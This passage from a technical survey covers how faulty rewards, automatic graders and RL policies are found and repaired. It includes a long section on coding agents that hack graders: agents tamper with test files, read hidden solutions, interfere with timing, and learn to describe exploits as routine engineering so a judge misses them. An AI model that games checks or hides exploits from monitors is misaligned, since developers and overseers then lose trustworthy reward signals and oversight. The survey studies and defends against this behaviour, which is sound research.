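The method, called PBRR, trains an agent on the current reward and shows people pairs of episodes, one from this agent and one from a reference policy, such as a program that imitates human drivers. It then adjusts the correction g to fit their preferences. If the old reward ranks a pair correctly, PBRR pushes g toward zero for both episodes. If it ranks the pair wrongly, PBRR favors lowering the worse episode's reward and leaving the better one's unchanged. Both biases weaken as more data comes in.

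The researchers tested PBRR on traffic, pandemic and diabetes tasks from Pan and colleagues' study and on a small grid world. It beat the reference policy in all four and matched or beat every alternative by the end, including learning a reward from scratch. One alternative used the flawed reward but kept the agent close to the reference policy. This worked less well because the reference policies weren't very good. A program that knew the true reward supplied all the preferences, and each result averages only three training runs. In the diabetes task, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the agent worse, so some of the original problem may have remained.

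The highway example would be hard for a method of this kind. Someone who judges only the result would probably prefer a fast drive without a crash (150 points) to the careful drive (110), and the careful drive to a crash halfway (75). The flawed reward already ranks the three drives in that order, so PBRR would leave it unchanged, even though it still favours the wrong driver overall.

People would have to judge the risk the driver took and mark down a fast drive through dense traffic even when it ended well. The paper's proof that PBRR eventually does at least as well as the reference policy relies on preferences of this kind, and assumes that people compare each decision with the best one available and never make a mistake. In the experiments, preferences depended instead on the total true reward of each episode.

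## How are automatic graders of language-model agents tested and repaired?

When developers train a language model to write software, an automatic grader scores each answer, and the score is the reward. The grader may run unit tests, which compare a program's output with the expected output, check a formal proof, or ask another language model to apply a rubric (a written list of criteria). Because the grader is the reward function, it has a reward-specification fault if it gives full marks for work that doesn't do the task. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) describes an early case from GenProg, a program that evolved code by trial and error. Its task was to sort a list, and it returned an empty one because the grader checked only that the output was in order.

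### A correct checker and a weak specification

A grader's specification states what an answer must do, and its checker decides whether the answer does it. Either can fail without the other. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) describes a case in which the checker worked correctly. Tan trained a model to write programs in Dafny, a language in which each program comes with a formal specification and a verifier tries to prove that the program meets it for every possible input. The model earned full reward when the proof succeeded and a small reward when the code only compiled.

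The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Tan then read the model's answers to five of these tasks. One specification required only that the result not be negative, so a program that always returned zero passed. Another contained a function that calculated the answer, and the model called it. The proofs were correct in both cases, so a better verifier would have accepted the same programs. The second program gives the right answers, but a model learns little from a task whose specification already contains the solution.

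Tan then had a language model rate 2,334 Dafny tasks for difficulty, for how well the specification matched the written description, and for how much of the solution it gave away. Of these, 1,149 passed the filter. In a new run on these tasks, the held-out reward peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. These lower rewards don't show how much of the earlier 0.581 came from weak specifications, because the filter also removed trivial tasks.

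KernelBench, a set of tasks in which a model writes fast programs for graphics chips, had a reasonable specification but a faulty checker. A submitted program had to compute the correct result in less time than a reference program. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* that the submitted program could interfere with the grader's clock, so the grader recorded speeds that the program never reached.

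To tell a faulty checker from a faulty specification, a developer can compare an accepted answer with the written specification. The checker is faulty if the answer doesn't meet the specification, and the specification is faulty if the answer meets it but isn't what the designers wanted. The two faults are harder to separate with unit tests, because the test cases often serve as both specification and checker.

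### Checking answers afterwards

Gabor and colleagues gave coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems, with the test cases and the test script in a folder that the agents could edit. They compared three ways of detecting exploits:

- **Held-out tests.** They hid 30 per cent of each problem's test cases, up to ten, and ran them after the agent had finished. A program with memorised answers should pass the visible cases and fail these.
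- **File changes.** They flagged any edit to the test files or deletion of them.
- **Model judges.** They asked language models whether the submitted code was a genuine attempt.

Held-out tests missed half of the 14 cases of reward hacking in the results for three commercial agents. Seven cases passed the visible tests and failed a held-out one. Four passed every test, and three failed even the visible tests, so a check limited to successful runs would overlook those three. The held-out tests also flagged four legitimate programs that were too slow or missed a rare case. Three other programs used shortcuts that happened to work for every test case, including the held-out ones.

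The file-change check caught only one agent, Google's Gemini CLI, which edited the test script once and deleted it several times after passing. All of its solutions in those runs were correct. This check can't detect memorised answers, because an agent can memorise answers without editing a test file.

The best judges did better. GPT-5 missed two of 12 exploits, or 17 per cent, and wrongly flagged about 1 per cent of the other submissions. With only 12 exploits, the real miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 48 per cent. People only spot-checked the submissions that no method had flagged, so the judges may have missed more exploits.

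Faulty tests seem to lead agents to exploit the grader. Nine of the 154 problems had tests that rejected some correct answers or broke the problem's own rules. The agents exploited the grader in nine of 27 attempts at these problems and in five of 435 attempts at the rest.

In a larger comparison, *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models as judges on 5,021 examples from public datasets. The most accurate was right 93 per cent of the time, and false-alarm rates ranged from 2 to 35 per cent. On long runs in which an agent used tools, the four strongest judges with full results were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate, and the share of exploits they caught was 25 to 28 points lower.

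Even a low false-alarm rate matters when faults are rare, as it did with the rules that described STARLA's failures. If 1 per cent of runs are exploits, a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent produces about two false alarms for every exploit.

Judges also rely heavily on what the agent writes about its own work. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) set a judge's threshold so that it flagged 5 per cent of honest runs. The judge caught 82 per cent of exploits when given the agent's reasoning, but 44 per cent when given only the commands and their results.

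### Finding the start of an exploit in rubric-based training

If a model judge supplies the reward, there may be no hidden test cases to compare it with. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted a known bias in the reward:

reward = rubric score + 0.5b.

Here b is 1 if the answer has a chosen feature, such as certain words or self-praise, and 0 otherwise. Because the researchers could track the reward and the rubric score separately, they could see when the model began to collect the bonus instead of improving its answers. The model did this in six of eight runs.

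The model began exploiting a bias sooner when the favoured feature was more common in good answers. On instruction-following tasks, the odds of the favoured words appearing were 1.09 times as high in good answers as in bad ones, and exploitation began around step 116. For self-praise, the odds ratio was 0.53, and exploitation began around step 478. A bias towards a feature common in good answers is therefore likely to be exploited early, and it may also be harder to notice.

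Wang and colleagues then built a detection agent that is given the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the planted bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, proposes a likely shortcut and counts how often that shortcut appears over time. Its estimates of when exploitation began were off by 20 steps on average, compared with 33 for the best general coding agent. Monitors that judged the reasoning at each step in isolation missed the exploitation in three of the six runs. Each run contained one planted bias that the model exploited, so the comparison doesn't measure false alarms or performance on a mixture of biases. The agent doesn't repair the grader, so the developer still has to do that.

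### Planting weaknesses that a program can check

If testers plant a weakness and record which agents use it, they don't have to judge answers afterwards. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) puts text games inside a software layer that handles every action. For each planted weakness, a function returns 1 if an action uses it and 0 otherwise. The weaknesses include a hidden file containing the solution, a bug in the game's code and, in two-player games, access to the opponent's instructions.

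Across 12 models, agents used a planted weakness in an average of 17 per cent of trials, each a series of three games. The rate depended strongly on the weakness. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60 per cent of trials but opened the hidden solution in 10 per cent. In a separate experiment with five models, agents exploited weaknesses more often as the games got harder.

In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) applied the idea to Terminal Bench, a widely used set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. They gave each of 89 tasks a folder containing its solution and tests, and logged every access to those files. The table shows how often each model opened them.

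| Model | No added instruction | General warning against exploits | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |

The middle column is the most realistic because developers can warn an agent against exploits in general but can't name a weakness they don't know about. The paper calls the method "sound but not complete". Every flag records a real access, but the method counts an agent as honest if it exploits the original task in some other way, so the true rates may be higher.

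Not every access is clearly an exploit. The notice in the folder explains what the files are for but doesn't forbid reading them. In one run without an added instruction, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them. The designers can tell from the log that an agent opened a file, but they still have to decide whether opening it was wrong.

Each of these environments measures how an agent responds to a particular opportunity to cheat. They can't reveal an unknown weakness in a grader, and an agent's exploit rate in one environment doesn't predict its rate in another. Four of the models in the table exploited at most 2 per cent of EvilGenie's tasks, but 78 to 100 per cent of those in ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions and an agent can pass only by using an exploit. Of these four, GLM-5.2 had the highest rate on the planted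 folder and the lowest on ImpossibleBench.

### How many graders can agents exploit?

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 1,860 terminal tasks from five sets. Three models were told to pass without solving the task, and they couldn't see the grader's code. They found exploits in 409 tasks (22 per cent), including 47 of the 89 in Terminal Bench 2.0. A model judge separated exploits from honest solutions, and people who checked the first 49 exploitable tasks found no mistakes.

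The exact numbers are uncertain, because three papers from overlapping teams give different counts for the same 3,632 exploit runs:

| Paper | Exploitable tasks | Tasks examined | In Terminal Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bercovich and colleagues, April | 331 | 1,860 | 14 of 89 |
| Zhong and colleagues, June | 323 | 1,968 | 13 of 89 |
| Zeng and colleagues, October | 409 | 1,860 | 47 of 89 |

The total of 1,968 counts 108 shared tasks twice. The June and October papers both report 238 exploitable tasks from SETA, the largest source, so the whole increase comes from the other sources, where the count doubled from 85 to 171. The October paper's description of the audit doesn't explain why. A range of 16 to 22 per cent for the share of exploitable tasks is safer than either paper's figure, and the share for Terminal Bench 2.0 could be anywhere from 15 to 53 per cent.

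Bercovich and colleagues found that 62 per cent of the exploit runs passed with a program that contained no real logic, which suggests that the tests checked too little. In about 15 per cent, the agent read the grader's code or answers, and in 12 per cent it replaced system programs. A run could belong to several categories, but most didn't involve tampering with the grader.

An elicited exploit proves that a weakness exists and that a current model can find it, but not how often a model would use it without being told to. The audit may also underestimate the problem, since a failed attack doesn't prove that a grader is secure. When Zeng and colleagues had the newer Claude Opus 5 attack 102 Terminal Bench tasks, it succeeded on 87 per cent within three attempts. With access to the grader's code, it succeeded on all 102.

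In ordinary training, nobody tells the model to cheat, but every exploit it finds earns reward and becomes more likely. Tan's model learned to use weak specifications in this way. In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 256 coding tasks with exploitable graders. Exploits were rare for the first 50 steps but made up 66 per cent of attempts in the last ten of 160 steps. This rate isn't typical of ordinary training either, because the researchers had chosen exploitable tasks and first trained the model on 3,000 examples of exploits.

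### Attack, patch and check

Developers usually repair a grader by hand after someone reports an exploit. Zhong and colleagues automated the process with three language-model agents:

1. A hacker gets up to three attempts to pass the grader without doing the task. It can read the grader's code.
2. If an attempt succeeds, a fixer changes the grader to reject it.
3. A solver attempts the task honestly. The change is kept only if the solver passes.
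4. The hacker attacks the new version, and the loop continues until it fails or the budget runs out.

Fixers could also share their repairs between tasks. This helped most on KernelBench, where every task uses the same grader.

Gemini 3 Flash served as both hacker and fixer, and the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro then attacked the results. On KernelBench, the success rate fell from 62 per cent to zero for attacks based on published exploits and from 76 per cent to zero for attacks without hints. But the repaired grader also rejected every honest program in the evaluation. To save time, the researchers used a fixed reference solution in place of a solver. That solution never used the standard method for adding custom code, so it still passed when the fixers blocked the method. After the researchers had the fixer relax two of its defences, 98 per cent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest programs passed, as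 many as before the repair, and the attacks still failed.

On 77 Terminal Bench tasks, with a real solver in the loop, the results were less dramatic:

| Attempts by Gemini 3.1 Pro that passed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks based on published exploits | 50% | 39% |
| Attacks without hints | 39.2% | 16.7% |
| Honest attempts | 76.1% | 65.2% |

The pass rate for honest solutions fell by about a seventh. In one task, for example, the agent had to debug a statistical model, and the fixer added a test that compared the program's calculations with a reference. The test stopped agents from faking a successful result, but it also rejected honest solutions that changed the calculation legitimately.

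Some graders can't be repaired by changing their code. One task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times so that nobody can recover it. The grader runs in a container without access to the underlying disk, so it can't check whether the agent overwrote the file or only deleted it.

### Weaker models against stronger ones

Zeng and colleagues add two safeguards to this loop. Before the loop starts, they move the grader to a separate workspace and copy in only the files needed for scoring, so the agent can't change the grader directly. They then accept a patch only if a reviewer confirms that it doesn't weaken the task, known honest solutions still pass, and a new solver succeeds without having seen the reference solution.

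The last check catches mistakes that tests on the known solutions miss. In one task, a patch accepted all 11 known solutions but left out a file that a new honest solution needed. The new solver failed, and the fixer restored the file.

GPT-5.6 Luna repaired the Terminal Bench graders in up to 15 rounds, and stronger models then attacked the repaired graders. The table shows the share of Claude Opus 5's attempts that succeeded on the 102 tasks.

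| Type of attempt | Original grader | Separate workspace only | After all repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Attack without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attack with published exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attack with access to the grader's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Moving the grader stopped most of the published exploits, many of which depend on interfering with the grader's surroundings. But the move did little against an attacker who could read the code and look for weak checks. Even after all the repairs, such an attacker succeeded at least once on 72 per cent of the tasks.

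The repairs cost about $1.45 per task in model fees, excluding some of the judging and review. They lowered the honest pass rate only slightly on Terminal Bench, but on SETA, Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest pass rate fell from 92.5 to 84.5 per cent. Zeng and colleagues counted every passing attempt in this group as honest, so part of the drop could come from shortcuts that the model took without being told to and that the repaired graders rightly rejected.

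Attack rates alone would be a misleading measure of a repair, because a grader that rejected everything would stop every attack. Without the three checks, the loop lowered the attack rate with access to the code further, to 57.5 per cent, but the honest pass rate fell to 71.2 per cent.

### Repair during training

Zeng and colleagues repaired graders without training a model on them, while Lu and colleagues repaired graders during training. Lu's program scores each attempt as usual, so disguising an exploit brings the model no immediate benefit. The program then checks what the code did for signs of an exploit, such as reading a file of answers, and has a second model patch the grader for later training steps. A patch must leave the task unchanged, block the exploit and accept known good solutions. The program also copies successful patches to similar tasks.

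The researchers compared this method with other defences, then tested the trained models on 120 new tasks with unrepaired graders. They used a separate check to determine whether each solution was correct.

| Defence | Exploits during training | New tasks solved within eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 21.7% |
| Penalise what a judge flags from reasoning and code | 39.6% | 24.2% |
| Penalise what the code checks flag | 0.14% | 38.3% |
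| Drop any task with a flagged attempt | 44.6% | 21.7% |
| Ignore flagged attempts | 0.23% | 40.0% |
| Repair before training, each task separately | 37.2% | 20.8% |
| Repair before training and copy patches | 0.05% | 41.7% |
| Repair during training and copy patches | 0.06% | 46.7% |

When the judge penalised exploits, the model learned to describe them as routine engineering, and after step 67 the judge caught fewer than 1 per cent of them. Dropping tasks with flagged attempts removed 251 of the 256 tasks by step 55, partly because one false alarm among 16 attempts was enough to remove a task. Ignoring flagged attempts worked better but often left the model with nothing to learn from on hard tasks.

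The advantage of repairing during training is less certain than the failure of the weaker defences. The difference between 46.7 and 41.7 per cent amounts to only six tasks, and the 20 training runs covered nearly as many conditions, so most results come from one run each.

Lu and colleagues also argue that false alarms do not lead to patches. If the program flags a valid solution by mistake, a patch would have to reject that solution and accept the reference solution, which is impossible if the tests treat all valid solutions alike. None of the program's 448 false alarms led to a patch. But the KernelBench patches show that this assumption can fail, because they accepted the reference solution and rejected other honest programs.

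Another experiment used 32 tasks whose only weakness was having just two or three test cases each. In one task, the correct answer to both sample cases was 1, and the model wrote a program that returned 1 for a whole class of inputs. To find such gaps, Lu and colleagues ran several passing programs on new inputs. If two programs disagree, at least one is wrong, so the tests are too weak. Adding test cases based on these disagreements cut the exploit rate from 22.3 to 2.1 per cent.

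Repairing the grader late didn't undo what the model had already learned. Lu and colleagues began repairing the graders when a model was already exploiting them in 88 per cent of its training attempts. Exploits in training stopped within two steps, but after 80 steps the model still exploited unrepaired graders in 86 per cent of its attempts at new tasks.

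## How is a failing policy diagnosed and repaired?

After developers repair a faulty reward function or grader, they still have to retrain any policy that learned from it or correct the policy's actions while it runs. A policy can also fail when the reward is sound, and then retraining or correction may be the only repair needed.

Suppose a search has found several hundred starting states from which the highway car crashes. Training the car further from those states can repair the policy if its earlier training included too few such situations, and the agents tested with Indago learned to pass their failed tests this way. If the reward is wrong, however, further training reinforces the behaviour that caused the crashes. If fast driving from these states ends in a crash half the time, it averages 150 − 75 × 0.5 = 112.5 points, still more than the 110 points from careful driving. Adding a penalty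 of 1,000 points per crash would lower the average to −387.5, and the same extra training would then teach the car to slow down.

Before retraining, a developer can check whether the reward favors dangerous driving by finding a safe way to drive from the failing states, running both kinds of driving many times and comparing their average rewards. Comparing one episode of each could mislead, because a dangerous drive that crashes at step 75 earns only 75 points, even if dangerous driving earns more on average. If the dangerous driving does earn more, the reward needs correcting first. If the safe driving earns more, further training may help, unless the training code is faulty. For instance, a program that never updates its target network will probably waste the extra episodes.

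### Finding the decision that mattered

A failing episode can contain hundreds of harmless decisions and one that made the crash hard to avoid. *AUTOREPAIR* (Lyu, Song and colleagues, 2023) uses a formal requirement to look for that decision. In its example, a car must stay more than 5 metres behind the car in front. The run's score is the smallest gap during the run, in metres, minus 5. A negative score means a violation, so a gap that shrinks to 3 metres violates the requirement with a score of −2.

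Their tool, AutoRepair, first marks the period in which the gap was too small. The mistake, braking too late, came before that period, so the tool searches for a replacement stretch of control commands that starts no later than the violation starts and ends no later than it ends. The search favors replacements that raise the score and change the original commands as little as possible. In the example, the replacement makes the car brake sooner, which shows the developer what to change. Lyu and colleagues assume that the controller's decisions caused the violation, so the method can't reveal a faulty simulator or reward.

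*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* lists several explanation methods that give a developer other kinds of clue. HIGHLIGHTS picks out short clips of the policy's most important moments, and counterfactual analysis shows how the outcome would differ if the agent had acted otherwise. Reward decomposition splits the reward into its components. For the highway car, it would show points for speed and nothing for avoiding collisions, which would lead the developer to examine the reward function.

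There is some evidence that explanations help people find faults. In one study the paper cites, non-experts examined a Space Invaders agent that couldn't see its own ship. Showing them altered game states raised their rate of identifying the flaw from 57 to 90 per cent. In another, people who watched fixed HIGHLIGHTS clips made more correct first guesses than people who could query the agent's behaviour. The second group did better only after checking their guesses repeatedly.

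The paper proposes a benchmark called EvalXRL to compare explanation methods by how well they help repair broken agents. It is a design with no results yet, so nobody knows whether the methods help more with reward faults than with others. The nine planned malfunctions are:

| Part affected | Planned malfunctions |
|---|---|
| Reward | Clipping that makes large and small treasures look equal; a step penalty that makes hovering near small treasures pay; a large treasure worth 1.5 instead of 10; exploitable rewards for cooling and for traffic lights |
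| Discount factor | 0.3 instead of 0.99 |
| Sensor | A temperature reading that is 5°C too high |
| Conditions of use | Training in summer and use in winter; training on off-peak traffic and use at rush hour |

The treasure game shows why diagnosis is hard. All four of its faults can make the agent settle for small treasures. With a discount factor of 0.3, for example, a treasure worth 1 reached on the second step has a present value of 0.3, while one worth 10 reached on the fifth step has a present value of only 0.08. A developer watching the agent would see much the same behaviour whether the discount factor or the reward was wrong.

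In the benchmark, a language-model coding agent tries to repair each broken agent with the help of one explanation method. It can read the code, run experiments and retrain the agent. The repair score is

(performance after repair − broken performance) / (sound performance − broken performance),

limited to the range from 0 to 1. If a sound agent scores 100, the broken one 40 and the repaired one 85, the repair score is 0.75. The researchers plan to run each combination of fault and method at least six times and subtract the score that the coding agent gets without any explanation method. This matters because the coding agent might find a wrong number in the reward just by reading the code. A second comparison tells it what the fault is, which separates the difficulty of finding the fault from the difficulty of fixing it.

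One of the paper's hypotheses is that some explanations will make repairs worse by drawing attention to a real symptom that isn't the cause. For the reward faults, scores will be meaningful only if the benchmark measures performance with the original reward. The design keeps the scoring environment in a separate container that the coding agent can't change.

### Retraining on good examples

Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, retrain an agent on examples of what it should have done:

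1. A search finds one complete solution to the task. A genetic algorithm then varies it to produce many successful episodes, favouring high returns and unfamiliar states.
2. As in Tappler's earlier search-based tests, the agent starts where the search turned back from danger, and the testers record where it fails. They replace one action in a hundred with a random one, to see whether small slips cause failures.
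3. The program collects steps from the successful episodes that pass close to each failure.
4. The agent trains on a mixture of these steps and its own experience. The share of good examples rises slowly from zero to half, to avoid a sudden change in the training data. An extra term in the loss pushes the Q-value of the demonstrated action above the others.
5. The agent trains in the environment again, still with the examples in the mixture, and the testers repeat the tests.

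Tappler and colleagues tried this on two levels of the video game Super Mario Bros. In each, they took one agent that had trained for 15,000 episodes and repaired it five times. For comparison, they trained it for another 15,000 episodes without the examples. The extra training didn't make the agent safer in either level, and in Level 4 it could make the agent less safe, even though the reward subtracted points for losing a life.

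The first repair of Level 4 also made the agent less safe overall. It mostly fixed the original test failures, but the agent began to fail other tests. After a second repair, one of the 16 tests still failed in three of the five runs. In Level 3, the first repair removed almost all test failures, but the agent then got stuck at a point that no test covered, and its return stayed low. A developer who looked only at the test results would have missed this problem and stopped there. The researchers added examples from around that point, which raised the return and kept the failure rate low.

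They also repaired an agent that had to cross rooms containing lava. According to the text, the share of failed tests fell from 16 to 0.62 per cent, but the axis of the accompanying chart stops at 3 per cent, so 16 may be a misprint for 1.6. The text also calls a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points exceptionally high, which makes more sense if the original rate was 1.6 per cent. In that case, the repair removed about 60 per cent of the failures instead of 96 per cent.

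Good examples can partly compensate for a wrong reward, because they show the agent which actions to take regardless of the reward those actions receive. But the search that produces the examples also favours high returns. For the highway car, the search might collect fast drives through dense traffic that happened to end well, and the repair would then teach the car to take the same risks.

### Retraining on the crashes themselves

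Kang and colleagues tried a simpler repair on the BipedalWalker robot. They trained the agent on its own crashes, without examples of what it should have done. The training data contained 10,000 steps from crashes and 90,000 normal steps. Each crash step was ten times as likely to be sampled as a normal step, so crashes supplied about 53 per cent of what the agent trained on. They repeated this with crashes from each test generator, then ran the same generator on the retrained agent for another 12 hours.

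They also ran every retrained agent on the same 1,000 random tests. The original agent had failed 16 of them. The last two columns show numbers of tests, calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Source of crashes | Crashes found before | Crashes found after | Random tests failed after | Of these, new failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 4,399 | 4,044 | 26 | 20 |
| MDPFuzz | 8,952 | 7,203 | 13 | 9 |
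| CureFuzz | 804 | 804 | 17 | 13 |
| G-Model | 773 | 664 | 13 | 11 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 85 | 75 | 16 | 14 |
| QDFuzz | 2,418 | 1,414 | 19 | 15 |

The retraining repaired most of the old failures. By subtraction, each retrained agent still failed only two to six of the 16 tests that the original agent had failed. But it also failed 9 to 20 tests that the original had passed. Even the best agents failed 13 tests in total, compared with the original's 16, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

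When each agent was tested again with the generator whose crashes it had been retrained on, the agent retrained on QDFuzz's crashes improved most, with 41.5 per cent fewer crashes. But MDPFuzz found 31 per cent more crashes in that agent than in the original, and random testing found 15 per cent more. The agent retrained on SeqDivFuzz's crashes was the only one in which every generator found fewer crashes, by 2 to 80 per cent, but it failed as many random tests as before.

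The number of crashes found in a fixed period is a poor measure of repair. After retraining on crashes from random testing, the agent failed more of the 1,000 random tests, but 12 hours of random testing found 8 per cent fewer crashes. This may be because the session after retraining ran fewer tests. CureFuzz's crash count, unchanged at 804, is also hard to interpret because the tool may stop using a seed after its first crash.

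AutoRepair combines the two approaches by turning failures into good examples. It finds better commands for a failing run, adds the corrected run to the training data, and retrains the controller. Lyu and colleagues tested it on six simulated controllers for cars, engines and water tanks. They trained these controllers with supervised learning, so the results may not carry over to policies trained on rewards.

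The search usually finds several acceptable corrections, and Lyu and colleagues compared three rules for choosing one, testing each on six controllers. The share of safe runs in new tests rose in 12 of the 18 combinations and fell in the other six. One engine controller improved from 85.4 to 99.6 per cent, while one cruise controller fell from 97.4 to 76.0 per cent. Every controller improved under at least one rule, but no rule improved all six controllers. Someone using the tool would therefore have to try several rules and choose between them on separate tests.

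The search is also slow. Correcting one failing run took 3 to 11 minutes on average, depending on the controller. For the cruise controller with the most failures, correcting all 1,800 failing runs took nearly 12 days of computing time.

### Correcting actions while the agent runs

A shield checks each action before the environment receives it and blocks those that would lead to a violation. The policy stays the same, so the shield can't cause forgetting the way retraining does. Lyu and colleagues point out that many shielding methods assume a finite number of states, and that blocking a single action may not be enough in a physical system that moves continuously.

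A braking car illustrates the second problem. At 30 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 6 metres per second every second, the car needs 30² / (2 × 6) = 75 metres to stop. If a stationary truck is 60 metres ahead, a shield that only then blocks acceleration is too late. The shield has to act while the truck is still more than 75 metres away, which requires a reasonably accurate model of how the car moves.

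*MORTAR* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses recorded runs to learn which actions are dangerous. It runs the policy 5,000 times for each task, adding random noise to the policy's actions so that enough runs fail. It scores each run by how well the run met a formal requirement, and gives every step in the run that same score. It then trains a small neural network to predict the score from a state and an action. The step scores are crude, because a harmless step in a failed run gets the same low score as the mistake that caused the failure.

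In use, the network scores each action the policy proposes. If the predicted score is negative, MORTAR changes the action slightly in the direction that raises the score, up to three times. It aims for a good score rather than the highest possible one, because the safest action may do nothing useful. It also limits how far an action can change, because sudden movements can make a robot unstable.

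Wang and colleagues tested this on five tasks with a simulated robot arm, using policies trained with PPO and with TRPO, another policy-gradient method. The table shows some of the success rates. SafeExp is an earlier method that corrects actions using a linear model of their effects. The strict versions of a task allow less error.

| Task and policy | No correction | SafeExp | MORTAR |
|---|---|---|---|
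| Putting a peg in a hole, PPO | 82% | 74% | 86% |
| Putting a peg in a hole, TRPO | 92% | 94% | 98% |
| Balancing a ball, PPO, strict | 21% | 20% | 29% |
| Reaching a point, TRPO, strict | 71% | 21% | 73% |
| Catching a ball, TRPO | 97% | 60% | 99% |

Across all 16 comparisons, MORTAR raised the success rate by only about two percentage points on average, partly because many policies already succeeded nearly every time. The result for TRPO on the standard ball-balancing task is unclear because the paper reports a fall from 100 to 93 per cent in one table and no fall in another. The "safety requirement" in these tests was only to complete the task, so the results don't show whether MORTAR prevents accidents.

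With SafeExp, a bad model of the robot turned many good actions into failures, and other correction methods could have the same problem. MORTAR added an average of 1.3 milliseconds per step, which is short enough for a robot that acts 60 times a second.

*Testing and Improving RL Policies via Rule Learning*, by Lopez-Miguel, Tappler and Bartocci, presents LEGIBLE, a tool that corrects a policy with rules extracted from it. The rules describe which decisions the policy makes and which it avoids, and LEGIBLE generalises them using knowledge of the task. For example, if a car has learned to brake for slow traffic in the left lane but not in the right, a generalised rule would cover both lanes. LEGIBLE enforces the generalised rules and checks which ones improve performance. An improvement also exposes a weakness, since it shows that the policy hadn't learned the general rule.

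*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* reports that LEGIBLE raised the total reward on a highway task by up to 273 per cent without retraining. Total reward is a reliable measure only if the reward function is right. If it ignored collisions, a rule that made the car faster and more dangerous could also raise the total.

### Predicting a failure before it happens

Zolfagharian (2024) argues in *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring* that testing before release cannot cover every situation an agent will meet. A monitor can watch the agent in use and warn of an approaching safety violation, so that another system can stop the agent or take over.

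*SMARLA* (2023) describes a monitor that groups states by their Q-values, as STARLA does. At each step, a random forest receives the list of groups that the episode has visited so far and estimates the probability of a violation. The monitor also calculates a range around this estimate,

mean ± 1.96 · σ / √m,

where σ is the standard deviation of the predictions of the m trees. It raises an alarm when the top of the range reaches 50 per cent. If 100 trees give an average of 45 per cent with a standard deviation of 30, the top of the range is about 51 per cent, so the alarm sounds although the average is below half.

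The researchers ran the monitor on 1,000 random episodes of each task:

| Task | Violations predicted | Average warning | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 99 of 99 | 105 steps | 11 |
| Mountain Car | 132 of 132 | 74 steps | 2 |
| Highway driving | 40 of 59 | 3 steps | 46 |

The monitor worked very well on the two simple tasks. On the highway, it missed a third of the collisions, and more than half of its alarms were false. Waiting to raise the alarm until the bottom of the range reached 50 per cent removed all the false alarms in Cart-Pole but only eight of the 46 on the highway. The average warning of three steps might be too short to avoid a collision. The researchers let every episode continue after the alarm, so they didn't test whether a warning could help prevent the failure.

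In all three tasks, a violation reduced the agent's total reward. In Cart-Pole, the agent stops earning points when the cart leaves the track, and the other two tasks subtract points for the violation. The Q-values therefore contained information about the danger. The monitor might do worse with a reward that ignores the violation, because safe and dangerous states could then have similar Q-values.

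Kang and colleagues trained monitors for BipedalWalker on the crashes from each generator. Their classifier received 25 consecutive steps, either the last 25 before a crash or a random stretch from a safe run. Its accuracy was 93 to 100 per cent, even on crashes from generators not used in its training. False-alarm rates were at most 5.2 per cent and usually below 1 per cent.

These accuracies look better than *SMARLA*'s on the highway, but the test was much easier. The robot may already be falling in the last 25 steps, so the monitor only needs to detect a fall that has begun. The test doesn't measure how early the monitor could warn of a fall. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.24 per cent can be a nuisance in continuous use. A safe run of 300 steps contains 276 overlapping stretches of 25 steps, so there would be about two false alarms for every three safe runs, though they would probably come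 in clusters.

### Choosing a repair

The methods differ most in the access they require. A developer who has the network and a simulator can use any of them, but a customer who receives a closed product can only add external components to it.

| Method | What it needs | Main cost | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tappler and colleagues' examples | Simulator, the network, and a way to recognise success and failure | Thousands of search and training episodes | Behaviour that the tests don't cover |
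| Kang and colleagues' crashes | Simulator, the network and old training data | 12 hours of testing, then 50,000 network updates | Tests that the agent used to pass |
| AutoRepair | Simulator, the network and a formal requirement | 3 to 11 minutes per failing run | Overall safety, if the retraining goes badly |
| Shield | A requirement and a model of the environment | Building the model | Progress on the task, if it blocks too much |
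| MORTAR | Simulator, a formal requirement and control over the actions | 5,000 runs per task and policy | Good actions that it misjudges |
| *SMARLA* | Q-values, a fixed list of actions and labelled runs | 2,200 to 4,000 runs per task | Nothing directly, but false alarms may stop the agent needlessly |

A shield or monitor can reduce the harm from a wrong reward without correcting the reward. If a shield keeps the highway car from hitting the one in front, the highway car still earns points for speed and may drive as close to the shield's limit as it can. It may also drive dangerously in ways that the written requirement doesn't mention.

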